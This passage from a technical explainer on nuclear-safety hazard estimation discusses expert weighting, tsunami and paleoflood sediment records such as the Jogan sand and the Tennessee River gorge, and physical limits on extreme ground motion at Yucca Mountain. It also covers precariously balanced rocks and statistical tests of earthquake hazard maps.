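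These scores measure agreement with the simulation, which is itself a hazard model. Musson and the other PEGASOS participants had made the same objection to Klügel's tests, and it applies equally here. Meng's exercise shows that the PEGASOS experts disagreed enough for the weights to matter, but it does not show which of them were right.

The merits of performance weights are still disputed. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, describes this as the main point of disagreement about how to combine judgments. The NRC's 2024 guidance draws mainly on existing guidance, and its trial projects could not determine which weights are most accurate.

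### From test questions to one-in-a-million events

Performance weights are easiest to defend when the test questions resemble the real ones. In the 1990s the NRC and the European Union jointly studied the consequences of reactor accidents, including how radioactive material would disperse through the air. Concentrations downwind of a release can be measured, so an expert's accuracy on measured cases is good evidence of their accuracy on unmeasured ones. The dispersion panel had 23 test questions, far more than most panels. Colson and Cooke use it to illustrate how experts' weights still shift when one question is removed.

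Analysts can't test experts on the frequency of a one-in-a-million pipe break, because nobody knows the true frequency. They have to test them on more common events and assume that experts who judge those well will also judge rare ones well. Mosleh and Feldman's comparison gives reason to doubt this assumption, since large errors were most common for the rarest events.

The scores also reflect only whether the truth fell above an expert's 95th percentile, not how far above, and the mean frequency of a rare event can depend heavily on the top 5% of the distribution. Two experts could therefore give identical percentiles and earn identical scores while holding very different views of the risk. For a panelist whose 95th percentile is 1,000 times the median, as happened for some of the largest breaks, the NRC calculated that two plausible curves through the same three percentiles gave means that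 differed by a factor of 28.

Questions about cracks and leaks would be more relevant tests for a LOCA panel than questions about the health of elderly men. An analyst in 2004 could have asked experts how many cracks and leaks in large pipes at US boiling-water reactors would need repair over the next two decades, and could now score their answers against Sallaberry and colleagues' count. If an expert had predicted the steep decline, their estimates of how often pipes crack would deserve more weight. But the score would not measure how well that expert judges how often a crack becomes a 31-inch break.

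## Extending the record with tsunami and flood deposits

The record of river and coastal floods can extend much further back than the record of reactor pipe breaks because some floods left sand behind. Where geologists can find and date that sand, analysts can count floods over thousands of years and rely less on expert judgment.

Suppose a tide gauge has run for 50 years without recording a large tsunami. The classical 95% upper bound is 3/50 a year, or one every 17 years, and the Jeffreys mean is 0.5/50, or one a century. Geologists dig in a nearby marsh and find three layers of tsunami sand in 3,000 years of mud. The Jeffreys mean becomes 3.5/3,000, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³ a year. The 95th percentile of the posterior is 6.5 times the 5th, compared with nearly 1,000 times for the gauge alone.

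This calculation assumes that tsunamis laid down all three layers, that every large tsunami left one, and that the dates are right. It covers only tsunamis large enough to reach the marsh, so the analyst still has to work out the minimum size.

### Identifying and dating tsunami sand

In July 869, an earthquake off northeastern Japan sent the Jogan tsunami, named after the era, across the plain around Sendai. Until the late 1980s, the main evidence for it was an official chronicle that describes collapsed buildings and a flooded plain. Geologists then found a sheet of sand in the marshes behind the beach. *Assessing the magnitude of the 869 Jogan tsunami using sedimentary deposits* (Sugawara, Goto and colleagues, 2012) reviews what geologists learned from the sand.

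Geologists usually push sampling tubes into the ground along a line running inland from the shore. A marsh normally builds up peat and mud, so a layer of sand within those deposits suggests a strong current. On the Sendai plain, geologists have used more than 100 excavations to trace a sand layer averaging 8 cm thick. It is more than 25 cm thick in places near the old shoreline and less than 5 cm more than 2.5 km inland. At one site closer to the sea, it has a sharp base and contains lumps of torn-up soil, which a fast current would leave. Geologists also found chemical elements from seawater and the remains of diatoms, microscopic algae whose species differ between salt, brackish and fresh water.

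Storm waves can also carry beach sand inland, but usually not as far as tsunamis do. Around Sendai Bay, river floods are more common than storm surges and can spread sand over the same flat ground. Geologists therefore look for a continuous layer far from both the sea and the rivers. On the steeper coasts to the north and south, most of the low ground lies beside rivers, so it is harder to tell what deposited a layer.

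Geologists date a layer by measuring the carbon-14 in plant remains above and below it. Plants stop taking in carbon when they die, and half of their remaining carbon-14 then decays every 5,730 years. At Sendai, geologists could also use ash from the Towada volcano's eruption in 915. The ash lies just above the sand, so the tsunami must have come shortly before the eruption.

### The Jogan tsunami before and after 2011

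The sand lies up to 3 or 4 km from today's coast, but rivers have extended the plain seawards since 869. Geologists estimate from the ages of old beach ridges that the shoreline was then about 1 km further inland, so the tsunami carried sand only 2 or 3 km.

Researchers next simulated tsunamis from different earthquakes and kept the earthquakes whose tsunamis flooded the areas where sand had been found. Before 2011, the favoured model was an earthquake of at least magnitude 8.4, on a fault 200 km long and 85 to 100 km wide that slipped 6 or 7 metres. Researchers at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) chose a fault that made the simulated water stop where the sand did. AIST's *Study on the 869 Jogan earthquake tsunami*, published after the 2011 disaster, acknowledges that the real fault was probably larger, because water usually goes further than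 sand.

The plain had much the same record as the marsh in the example, with three layers of tsunami sand in about 3,000 years. Researchers first estimated a recurrence interval of about 800 years, and by 2008 had widened this to between 600 and 1,300 years, which is a frequency of between 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁻³ a year. The Jeffreys range for three events in 3,000 years is wider, from 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.3 × 10⁻³, because chance could easily have produced two or five events instead of three. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi knew about the Jogan research but did not raise the plant's defences before the next such tsunami came.

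The March 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 or 9.1 and released eight to ten times as much energy as the earthquake in the Jogan model. The geologists had been roughly right about how often the plain floods but had underestimated how large the earthquake could be.

A tsunami can flood land well beyond the sand it leaves behind. *New insights of tsunami hazard from the 2011 Tohoku-oki event* (Goto, Chagué-Goff and colleagues, 2011) reports that the water reached 4.5 km inland on the Sendai plain, while sand more than half a centimetre thick stopped at 2.8 km, 62% of the way. A layer of mud with a high chloride content continued to the edge of the flood. In *Relationship between the maximum extent of tsunami sand and the inundation limit*, Abe, Goto and Sugawara (2012) took measurements along seven lines across the plain, where the water had reached between 0.6 and 4.0 km inland. The sand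 was between 0.1 and 4 cm thick at its inland limit, and a layer of 0.1 cm would be hard to find after 1,000 years of ploughing and root growth.

If the Jogan sand reached 3 km inland and sand stops at 62% of the flood distance, as in 2011, the water reached 4.8 km. If sand stops at 85%, as Sugawara's group had estimated from signs of soil erosion under the deposit, the water reached 3.5 km. The 2011 ratio may not apply to the 869 tsunami, because modern seawalls and raised roads affected the flow and concrete covered some of the ground that would have supplied sand. In modern tsunamis elsewhere, the ratio has ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%.

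A second reason was missing deposits. Before 2011, geologists had surveyed 14 sites on the coasts north and south of the main plains and found no Jogan layer. They rarely took this to mean that the tsunami had not reached a site. At four of the sites, older material lay above younger, a sign that something had disturbed the ground, and at two others the sediment from that period was gone. But without deposits on those coasts, a 200 km fault was long enough to explain the evidence. The 2011 fault slipped more than 6 metres over twice that length. After the disaster, geologists found possible Jogan deposits, made largely of gravel, at two sites on the northern coast.

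Researchers disagree on how the 869 Jogan tsunami compares with the 2011 one. After correcting for the old shoreline and the missing sand, Sugawara and colleagues estimate that the Jogan flood reached 70–88% as far inland as the 2011 flood. Shishikura, Sawai and colleagues, in *Comparison of tsunami inundation limit*, judge that the two floods were roughly the same size. Later simulations that include sand transport put the 869 earthquake near magnitude 9, though slightly below the 2011 one. An analyst should therefore treat the edge of the sand as the minimum distance the flood reached inland and include several larger floods in the logic tree. Even a correct reconstruction of 869 would not have set a maximum for 2011, because successive earthquakes on the same plate boundary can differ in size.

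### From flood sediment to river flow

Paleoflood hydrology, the study of old river floods, relies on similar evidence. Floodwater slows in caves, under overhangs and behind boulders, where it drops fine sand and silt. These slack-water sediments show that the river rose at least as high as they lie. High-water marks, such as lines of silt or driftwood and scars on trees, can show the peak more closely but seldom last as long. A sheltered surface with no flood sediment gives an upper limit on the river's height over the time the surface's soil has been building up. Precariously balanced rocks similarly give an upper limit on the strength of past earthquake shaking.

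Engineers then convert the water's height, or stage, into discharge, the volume flowing past each second. For steady flow in a uniform channel, they can use Manning's equation, which in metric units is

Q = (1/n) × A × R^(2/3) × S^(1/2)

Q is the discharge, A the area of the river's cross-section, and S the slope. R is A divided by the length of bed and bank that the water touches. The coefficient n is the roughness, which is higher for a forested bank than for a smooth bed. In a wide channel, a 10% increase in depth raises the discharge by about 17%. For a real river, a computer model calculates the energy lost between many cross-sections. The method assumes that the channel has kept its shape, so geologists prefer gorges with rocky beds.

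### Four thousand years on the Tennessee River

The Watts Bar, Sequoyah and Browns Ferry nuclear plants stand on the Tennessee River. In 2013 and 2014, the US Geological Survey (USGS) screened US nuclear sites for usable flood deposits and found several promising ones in the Southeast. It then carried out a full study with the NRC in a gorge near Chattanooga. *Improving Flood-Frequency Analysis with a 4,000-Year Record of Flooding* (Harden, O'Connor and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

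A gauge at Chattanooga has operated since 1874, but dams upstream have regulated the river since 1937, leaving only about 60 years of natural floods. The largest flood in the written record, in 1867, had a discharge of 459,000 cubic feet per second. The team identified 30 possible sites in the gorge and examined 17. They recognised river sand by its visible mica, which comes from mountains far upstream. The mica in the gorge's own rock can be seen only under a microscope. Stones that had fallen from the overhangs separated one flood layer from the next.

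Three sites were especially important for estimating the size of the largest floods.

| Site | Elevation, feet | Flood layers | Discharge needed to reach it, cubic feet per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff-n-Steph | 651 | Four in about 3,500 years, the latest probably from 1867 | 470,000 |
| Red Flower | 680 | One, probably from the mid-to-late 1600s | 1,100,000 |
| Broken Stem | 684 | None | 1,300,000 |

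The Red Flower flood was more than twice as large as the 1867 flood. The team found a deposit of similar age at another site of nearly the same height, so the evidence comes from more than one pit. They calculated the discharges with a model of the river without its dams, adjusting the roughness until the model matched high-water marks from 1867, 1875 and 1886 to within about a foot. Changing the roughness by 25% changed the calculated discharges by 18–28%, so they gave each old flood a range of 25% either way, which is 838,000 to 1,396,000 cubic feet per second for the Red Flower flood.

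The team found eight floods older than the written record. They used four of them in the frequency calculation, because they judged the geological record complete only since about the year 350, and only for floods about as large as the 1867 flood or larger.

### Combining a gauge with a threshold record

The gauge gives the largest flow of every year, while the sediments show only the floods that rose above a threshold. A likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible flood-frequency curve, can combine them. Let F(q) be the probability that a year's largest flow is no more than q, and f(q) the corresponding density. Suppose that k floods exceeded a threshold X during h years before the gauge, and that the discharge of the j-th was between lⱼ and uⱼ. If years are independent, then apart from a constant

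L = ∏ᵢ f(qᵢ) × F(X)^(h−k) × ∏ⱼ [F(uⱼ) − F(lⱼ)]

- The first product covers the gauged years, with flows qᵢ.
- F(X)^(h−k) covers the years in which the river left no trace, when the flow was X or less.
- The last product covers the k floods above the threshold. If nothing is known about their size except that they exceeded X, it becomes [1 − F(X)]^k.

The middle term is the main source of new information about rare floods. For example, two curves might fit a 50-year gauge record equally well, but the first might put the frequency of exceeding the threshold at one in 1,000 a year and the second at one in 10,000. The probability of no exceedances in those 50 years is 95% under the first curve and 99.5% under the second, which barely distinguishes them. Three exceedances in a 3,000-year geological record have a probability of 22% under the first curve and 0.3% under the second, which favours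 the first by a factor of nearly 70.

Harden and colleagues used different thresholds for different periods. From 2000 BC to AD 349, they assumed that the sediments would show only a flood at least as large as Red Flower. The threshold was 459,000 cubic feet per second from 350 to 1825, and 280,000 from 1826 to 1873, when residents wrote down large floods. They used the method in US federal guidelines, which combines the same kinds of data but fits a standard curve by matching its mean, spread and skew instead of maximising a likelihood.

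The table shows their estimates in cubic feet per second, with 95% confidence limits in brackets. The last column gives the estimates with the Red Flower flood reduced to 470,000, in case the river did not lay down the two highest deposits.

| Return period | Gauge and written record | With four older floods | With a smaller Red Flower flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 370,000 (340,000–450,000) | 400,000 (370,000–430,000) | 390,000 (360,000–420,000) |
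| 1,000 years | 450,000 (380,000–610,000) | 540,000 (480,000–620,000) | 490,000 (440,000–540,000) |
| 10,000 years | 520,000 (410,000–800,000) | 700,000 (600,000–900,000) | 580,000 (510,000–690,000) |

Adding the four floods raised the 1,000-year estimate by about a fifth and narrowed its confidence range by 38%. It raised the 10,000-year estimate by about a third.

The narrower range may give too much confidence in the curve, which fits the largest flood poorly. The curve's upper limit for the 10,000-year flood is 900,000, yet a flood of about 1.1 million happened within the past 4,000 years. One event in 4,000 years gives a Jeffreys mean of 1.5/4,000, or about one in 2,700 years. The 5th percentile is 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so the flood could still have been a rare event that happened in this period by chance, and its discharge might have been as low as 838,000. But a PSA needs frequencies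 at and below one in 10,000 a year, where the shape of the curve matters most and a single flood provides nearly all the evidence.

### Missing layers, wrong dates and changed conditions

Geologists are more likely to count too few floods than too many. A flood may barely reach a site, or may erode it and leave no deposit. Burrowing animals and roots can blur two layers into one. Harden's team also assumed that deposits of similar age at different sites came from the same flood unless they had strong evidence against it. Some of their lower sites had gaps of thousands of years in the record, probably because later floods had washed the sediment away.

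An analyst can include such errors in the calculation. Missing layers shorten the effective record, as unreported events at reactors do. If each event has probability d of leaving a layer that geologists recognise, the Jeffreys mean for n layers in T years is (n + 0.5)/(dT). Here are some alternatives for the marsh with three layers in 3,000 years.

| Assumption | Mean frequency, per year |
|---|---|
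| Three tsunamis, complete record | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| One layer is equally likely to be from a storm | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| One layer combines two tsunamis | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Erosion removed 1,000 years of mud | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Half of all tsunamis left no recognisable layer | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |

These can become branches of a logic tree. Every estimate is within about a factor of two of the first and far below the gauge's upper bound of 6 × 10⁻². But the choice of d is a judgment, and sediments that have lost most of their layers may look much like those from a coast that rarely floods.

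Dating errors can be large. At the Jeff-n-Steph site, charcoal from the third layer down dates from between AD 264 and 425. Optically stimulated luminescence, which measures how long ago sand grains were last in sunlight, dated the same layer to between 3822 and 2922 BC, more than 3,000 years earlier. Luminescence ages can be too old if the grains travelled in muddy water or at night, and charcoal can be older than the flood that buried it. The researchers preferred the younger date because it agreed better with other sites.

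Dating errors have little effect on a count of events as long as the event stays within the period covered. When the team moved the Red Flower flood from 1650 to 1050, the 1,000-year estimate stayed at 540,000. Dates matter more if the analyst assumes that large earthquakes recur at fairly regular intervals, because the current probability then depends on the time since the last one.

The landscape can also change during the record. As a floodplain builds up, the river has to rise higher to leave a new layer, so an old layer has a lower threshold than a recent one. *Incorporating alluvial hydrogeomorphic complexities into paleoflood hydrology* examines this problem and the uneven spread of sediment, using two cores taken 500 metres apart on the same bank of the Tennessee River in Alabama. On a coast that is growing seaward, such as Sendai's, analysts have to measure how far inland each layer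 reaches from where the shoreline was when the layer formed. If the climate has changed, they can restrict the count to a more recent period, though this leaves fewer events.

The flood frequencies from the gorge describe the natural river, but dams change how high it rises. In March 1973 the Tennessee rose to about 37 feet at Chattanooga. Without the reservoirs it would have reached about 52 feet, close to the level of the great flood of 1886. For a plant downstream of dams, an analyst therefore also has to model how operators would store and release the water.

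### Adoption in nuclear hazard studies

Dam engineers began using these records before the nuclear industry did. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers studied them as a way to reduce uncertainty when deciding which dams to repair first. Most earlier US work was in the dry West, and it was unclear whether flood layers would survive in wetter soils. After the Fukushima accident, EPRI paid for three projects along the Tennessee River to find out, according to the University of Alabama's *To Aid Utilities, Researchers Seek Ancient Floods Near Tennessee River*. *A paleoflood chronology and updated flood frequency analysis* has since combined four old floods on the French Broad, a tributary, with more than 150 years of gauge data.

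The NRC began a research programme on flood probabilities because its staff lacked guidance for such studies. Through it, the NRC paid the USGS to write guidelines for carrying out and reviewing paleoflood work. *Paleoflood Analyses for Probabilistic Flood Hazard Assessments* (Harden, Ryberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 workshop at which federal agencies and universities contributed to the guidelines.

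Even a good geological record is too short to support the lowest frequencies in a PSA. A complete 4,000-year record with no event gives a Jeffreys mean of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Lowering that to 10⁻⁶ a year would require a 500,000-year record, and the coast or river would have changed beyond recognition in that time.

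## Checking the rarest estimates against physical limits

Frequencies too low to test against any operating record or flood deposit can still be checked against physical limits. A fault can release only so much stress, and rock can transmit only so much shaking before it breaks. Seismologists developed this check for the nuclear waste repository planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

### From a safety rule to 11 g

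The rules for the repository let analysts ignore an event only if it had less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years. That is about 10⁻⁸ a year, or once in 100 million years. The rock that would hold the waste is 12.8 million years old, about an eighth of that time.

The earthquake hazard study for the site, completed in 1998, was the first to use Level 4 of the SSHAC process. It took three years and several dozen specialists. Its published results were mostly about shaking with a frequency of one in 10,000 a year, and the repository's contractor later extended the curves to 10⁻⁸. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, give the mean results for a hypothetical rock surface:

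| Frequency, per year | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 10⁻⁷ | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 10⁻⁸ | 11 g | 13 m/s |

Engineers used peak velocity, the highest speed the ground reaches, to predict damage to the buried waste containers. A 2010 search of more than 100,000 earthquake recordings found one acceleration above 2 g and two velocities above 2 m/s, the higher being 3.2 m/s. The search left out a 2008 Japanese earthquake that reached 4 g vertically. Most seismologists thought the highest values in the table were physically impossible.

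### How reasonable inputs gave an unbelievable result

The extreme values come from the scatter in the ground-motion models, which has no upper limit. Earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7 occur near Yucca Mountain only once in 50,000 to 100,000 years. Suppose one occurs every 50,000 years and the median acceleration at the site is 0.5 g. Half of these earthquakes would then exceed 0.5 g, one in 20 would exceed the level of shaking with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, and one in 2,000 would exceed the level with a frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year.

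According to Hanks and colleagues, one standard deviation of scatter typically multiplies the shaking by 1.5 to 2. The table compares two invented experts who disagree only about which end of that range is right.

| Frequency, per year | Share of earthquakes that exceed the level | Standard deviations above median | Shaking if scatter is 1.5 | Shaking if scatter is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 2 | 0 | 0.5 g | 0.5 g |
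| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 20 | 1.6 | 1.0 g | 1.6 g |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 200 | 2.6 | 1.4 g | 3.0 g |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 2,000 | 3.3 | 1.9 g | 4.9 g |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in 20 million | 5.3 | 4.3 g | 20 g |

The experts agree at 10⁻⁵ and differ by a factor of 2.6 at 10⁻⁸. If the analyst gives them equal weight, the mean curve reaches 4.3 g at 10⁻⁸, much closer to the second expert's figure. An expert who also doubled the median to 1 g would get 9.8 g.

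The experts chose medians and scatters that fitted recordings of ordinary strong shaking, and the calculation extended them to levels that nobody had recorded. It could therefore produce 11 g without anyone on the panel believing that such shaking was possible. The experts also disagreed, which raises the mean more at lower frequencies. In *Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2005), the contractor noted that the mean curve lay above the 85th percentile of the experts' curves at these frequencies.

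### What a fault can release and rock can transmit

In 2003 the DOE set up a committee under the seismologist Thomas Hanks to investigate, and then funded a five-year, $5 million research programme. Part of the research aimed to find an upper limit on the shaking. Andrews based the limit in *Deterministic Modeling of Physically-Limited Ground Motion* on two principles: a fault cannot release more stress than it has stored, and waves cannot carry more stress than the rock they cross can withstand.

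In *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) simulated an extreme earthquake on the Solitario Canyon fault, about a kilometre from the repository. They let friction almost vanish once the fault began to slip, so that it released nearly all its stress. They then looked for the rupture speed at which waves from every part of the fault reinforced each other most strongly at the repository. The simulated fault slipped 15 metres at the surface, more than twice the largest slip known from any earthquake of its type.

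Even this earthquake produced a horizontal velocity of only 4.3 m/s if the rock stayed elastic, and 3.6 m/s if the rock could yield. The extended 1998 curve gives about 11 m/s at the repository's depth for a frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year, three times the 3.6 m/s limit. Hanks and colleagues found that the mean curve exceeds this limit at every frequency below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

The limit is uncertain. Removing the remaining friction and starting with slightly more stress would raise the velocities by a third, while three-dimensional versions of a simplified simulation gave velocities about 40% lower than two-dimensional ones. Duan and Day (2010) found in *Sensitivity Study of Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain* that the result also depends on the fault's shape at depth and the strength of the shallow rock. An analyst should therefore use a range of possible limits, each with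 a weight. The PEGASOS study also considered limits based on the earthquake source and on the strength of the soil beneath the plants.

### Undamaged rock

Physical limits rule out impossible levels of shaking. The programme also looked for evidence that some physically possible levels had not occurred.

Gas bubbles left cavities in the volcanic rock at the repository's depth as it cooled. The cavities take up 10–30% of the rock's volume and weaken it, so strong shaking would have opened cracks between them. Geologists mapped the tunnel walls and found no such damage. Engineers crushed large samples in the laboratory, simulated the cracking on a computer, and calculated the ground velocity that would cause it. That velocity was about 1.0–2.3 m/s in a model with weaker rock and 1.8–4.9 m/s in one with stronger rock.

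Hanks and colleagues then asked how far the 1998 mean curve would have to fall for the rock's survival to be credible. With the weaker model, the curve implies damaging shaking 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, or 54 times in 12 million years. For the rock to have even a 5% chance of surviving undamaged, the frequency must be no more than 3 divided by 12 million, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is the 3/T rule for an empty operating record. The curve would therefore have to fall by a factor of 18 with the weaker model and 2.7 with the stronger one.

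The contractor went further and treated the velocity that would have damaged the rock as the highest credible velocity. Its capped hazard curve ends at about 5 m/s, which the uncapped curve reaches at a frequency of about 10⁻⁷ a year. The contractor admitted that the data could not prove that stronger shaking was rarer than the 10⁻⁸ threshold. Even a complete record of 12.8 million years without such shaking gives an upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is too high to show this. The contractor justified the cap by arguing that the Solitario Canyon fault had produced tens to hundreds of large earthquakes in that time, which gave extreme shaking many chances to occur.

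### Precariously balanced rocks

About 100 boulders and stacks of rock stand precariously on the mountain's western face. A strong enough earthquake would have toppled them, so they put an upper limit on past shaking, provided geologists can work out how easily they fall and how long they have been precarious.

Researchers estimated the first by measuring each rock's shape and simulating its rocking under different ground motions. They estimated the second by measuring chlorine-36, which cosmic rays produce in exposed rock. The amount shows roughly how long ago neighbouring blocks fell away and exposed the surface. Hanks and colleagues then applied the same 5% survival test to five of the rocks.

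| Evidence | Age, years | Velocity tested | Factor by which the 1998 mean must fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced rock "Matt Cubed" | 50,000–70,000 | 0.13 m/s | 21–30 |
| Balanced rock "Len" | 63,000–77,000 | 0.16 m/s | 5–7 |
| Balanced rock "Whitney" | at least 60,000–75,000 | 0.22 m/s | 12–15 |
| Balanced rock "Tripod" | 60,000–75,000 | 0.22 m/s | 22–27 |
| Balanced rock "Nichole" | at least 180,000–200,000 | 0.31 m/s | 35–39 |
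| Undamaged rock, weaker model | 12 million | 1.7 m/s | 18 |
| Undamaged rock, stronger model | 12 million | 2.8 m/s | 2.7 |

The ages are the weakest part of the argument. A boulder that has stood alone for 60,000 years may have become easy to topple only recently, as its base wore away. Desert varnish, a dark coating that builds up on exposed rock, shows only that the rocks have kept their present shape for at least about 15,000 years. The required reduction is proportional to the age, so using 15,000 years would shrink the factors for the balanced rocks to between about 1 and 6. Hanks and colleagues also tried models in which a rock gradually becomes less stable, and the hazard in these was still below the 1998 mean.

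The balanced rocks test estimates of moderate shaking, which has a frequency between about 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year on the reduced curves, so they cannot show directly what happens at 10⁻⁸. But they showed that the 1998 study's estimates were too high even where extrapolation was not the main problem. Hanks and colleagues attribute this to the ground-motion models of the mid-1990s. Newer models, based on many more recordings close to large earthquakes, predict weaker median shaking. By 2013, when the repository's future looked bleak, nobody had done a new hazard study for the site.

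### Balanced rocks near Diablo Canyon

Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020) later applied the method near an operating nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon in California. In *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, they studied seven rocks on the coast, about 6 km from the offshore Hosgri fault. They used beryllium-10, another product of cosmic rays, to date 31 samples from the surfaces around the rocks. The six youngest dates clustered at 21,000 years, give or take 2,400, and the team took this as the time since the rocks reached their present shape.

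The team then took the logic tree from the plant's hazard study, recalculated for the rocks' location, and deleted every branch that gave the most fragile rock less than a 5% chance of surviving. They rescaled the remaining weights. The mean acceleration at a frequency of one in 10,000 a year fell from 1.02 g to 0.74 g. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles shrank by 49%.

The 5% cutoff is crude because it removes all the weight from a branch that implies a 4% chance of the rock surviving, but none from a branch that implies 6%. Bayesian updating would multiply each branch's weight by the survival probability it implies, leaving those two branches with similar weights, both far below that of a branch that implies 90%.

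Rood and colleagues point out that balanced rocks can only lower a hazard estimate. This creates a selection problem, because geologists can study only the rocks that are still standing. If 20 sites had correct hazard curves and each had one rock with a 5% chance of surviving, one rock would survive on average, and a geologist who studied only that rock would wrongly reject its site's curve. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, also helped fund the study, according to Imperial College London's *Earthquake forecasting clues unearthed in strange precariously balanced rocks*. Both points are reasons to seek confirmation from more sites, though neither shows that the result is wrong.

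### Why not simply cut off the scatter?

Some analysts avoid extreme results by cutting off the scatter at two or three standard deviations. Hanks and colleagues reject this because they found no evidence for such a cutoff. Recorded peak velocities follow the lognormal curve up to at least three standard deviations. A cutoff at two would rule out the stronger shaking that about one earthquake in 44 produces.

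Such a cutoff also differs between models. In the earlier example, three standard deviations is 1.7 g for the first expert and 4 g for the second, although the strength of the rock is the same for both. A limit based on physics applies to all the models, but it is often too high to help. Rood and colleagues note that the calculated limits exceed anything most structures could be designed for.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

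A physical limit implies that stronger shaking has a frequency of zero, but the argument for the limit could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for this problem. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk study supplies only the first factor, P(X | A). In their example, a study puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the study's figure. Lowering the study's figure would hardly change the total.

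The same arithmetic applies to the simulation that gave a probability on the order of 10⁻¹² for crack growth breaking a main coolant pipe. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the simulation omits an important cause of cracking, and the probability of a break would then be one in a million, the total is 10⁻⁹. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes an even more extreme figure, a physicist's estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. No chain of reasoning is reliable enough to justify that as an overall probability.

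Ord and colleagues support their figure of one in 1,000 with estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny given to the top ones. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug doses were wrong. These are loose comparisons for a hazard study that a review panel has followed for years. The probability of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, so the formula shows that a lower limit exists but doesn't determine its value.

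One objection is that an error could just as easily mean the true probability is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when a calculated probability is already tiny, almost any alternative is higher. That depends on the calculation. At Yucca Mountain, the evidence suggested that a frequency of 10⁻⁸ was too high. The formula matters more for the cap meant to correct that estimate. The uncapped curve puts shaking of 5 m/s at about 10⁻⁷ a year. If the 3.6 m/s limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the uncapped curve applies in that case, the frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the rule allows analysts to ignore such shaking. At 20%, the frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁸ and they have to include it.

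A second, independent argument can lower the floor. If two such arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. The arguments from the simulated earthquake and the undamaged rock are nearly independent, because one starts from the stress on a fault and the other from cavities in a tunnel wall. But both rely on estimates of how the mountain's rock behaves under stress, so a mistake in those estimates could undermine both.

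## Testing earthquake hazard estimates against later earthquakes

Seismologists can use balanced rocks and undamaged tunnels to test a hazard estimate against shaking in the distant past. They can also publish an estimate, wait for earthquakes, and count how often the shaking exceeds it. Waiting for enough earthquakes at a single plant would take far too long. Pooling many sites shortens the wait, but doubling the number of sites cuts it by less than half.

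### What a count of exceedances can show

Take 190 nuclear sites, which is roughly how many the world has. Suppose each has a hazard curve, and that analysts read off the level of shaking with an exceedance frequency of one in 10,000 a year. If the curves are right and the sites are independent, 20 years should bring

190 × 20 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.38 exceedances

Two or more exceedances would then occur by chance 5.6% of the time, so rejecting the curves under the usual 5% rule requires at least three. The table shows how often three or more would occur if the true frequency were different.

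| True frequency, per year | Average exceedances in 20 years | Chance of none | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 (curves are right) | 0.38 | 68% | 0.7% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 32% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.8 | 2% | 73% |

The test would probably detect curves that were too low by a factor of ten, but would usually miss curves that were too low by a factor of three. It cannot detect curves that are too high, because zero exceedances is the most likely result even when the curves are right. Analysts would need enough data to expect 20 exceedances to have about an 80% chance of detecting a twofold overestimate, which would take about 1,000 years with 190 sites.

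One earthquake can shake several sites, so exceedances at different sites are not independent. Suppose the 190 sites form 19 groups of ten, and any earthquake that exceeds the level at one site exceeds it at the whole group. The average is still 0.38 exceedances per 20-year period, but 96% of periods have none and nearly 4% have ten or more. An analyst who assumed independence would put the chance of ten or more at about one in 80 billion, and after seeing ten would reject curves that were correct.

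In *The effect of stochastic dependence of observations on hazard validation studies*, Iervolino and Giorgio (2015) used an idealised earthquake zone to show that a hazard estimate that fails a test can pass once the test accounts for dependence between observations. In *On Multisite Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Giorgio and Iervolino proved that the hazards at several sites are independent only if no single earthquake can cause exceedances at more than one of them.

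### The dispute over hazard maps

The magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's Tohoku coast in March 2011 started an argument about whether PSHA works at all. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, criticised the Japanese government's 2010 hazard map, which was less than two years old when the earthquake struck. By their reading, the map gave the area less than a 0.1% chance of damaging shaking in 30 years, a rate of less than once in about 30,000 years.

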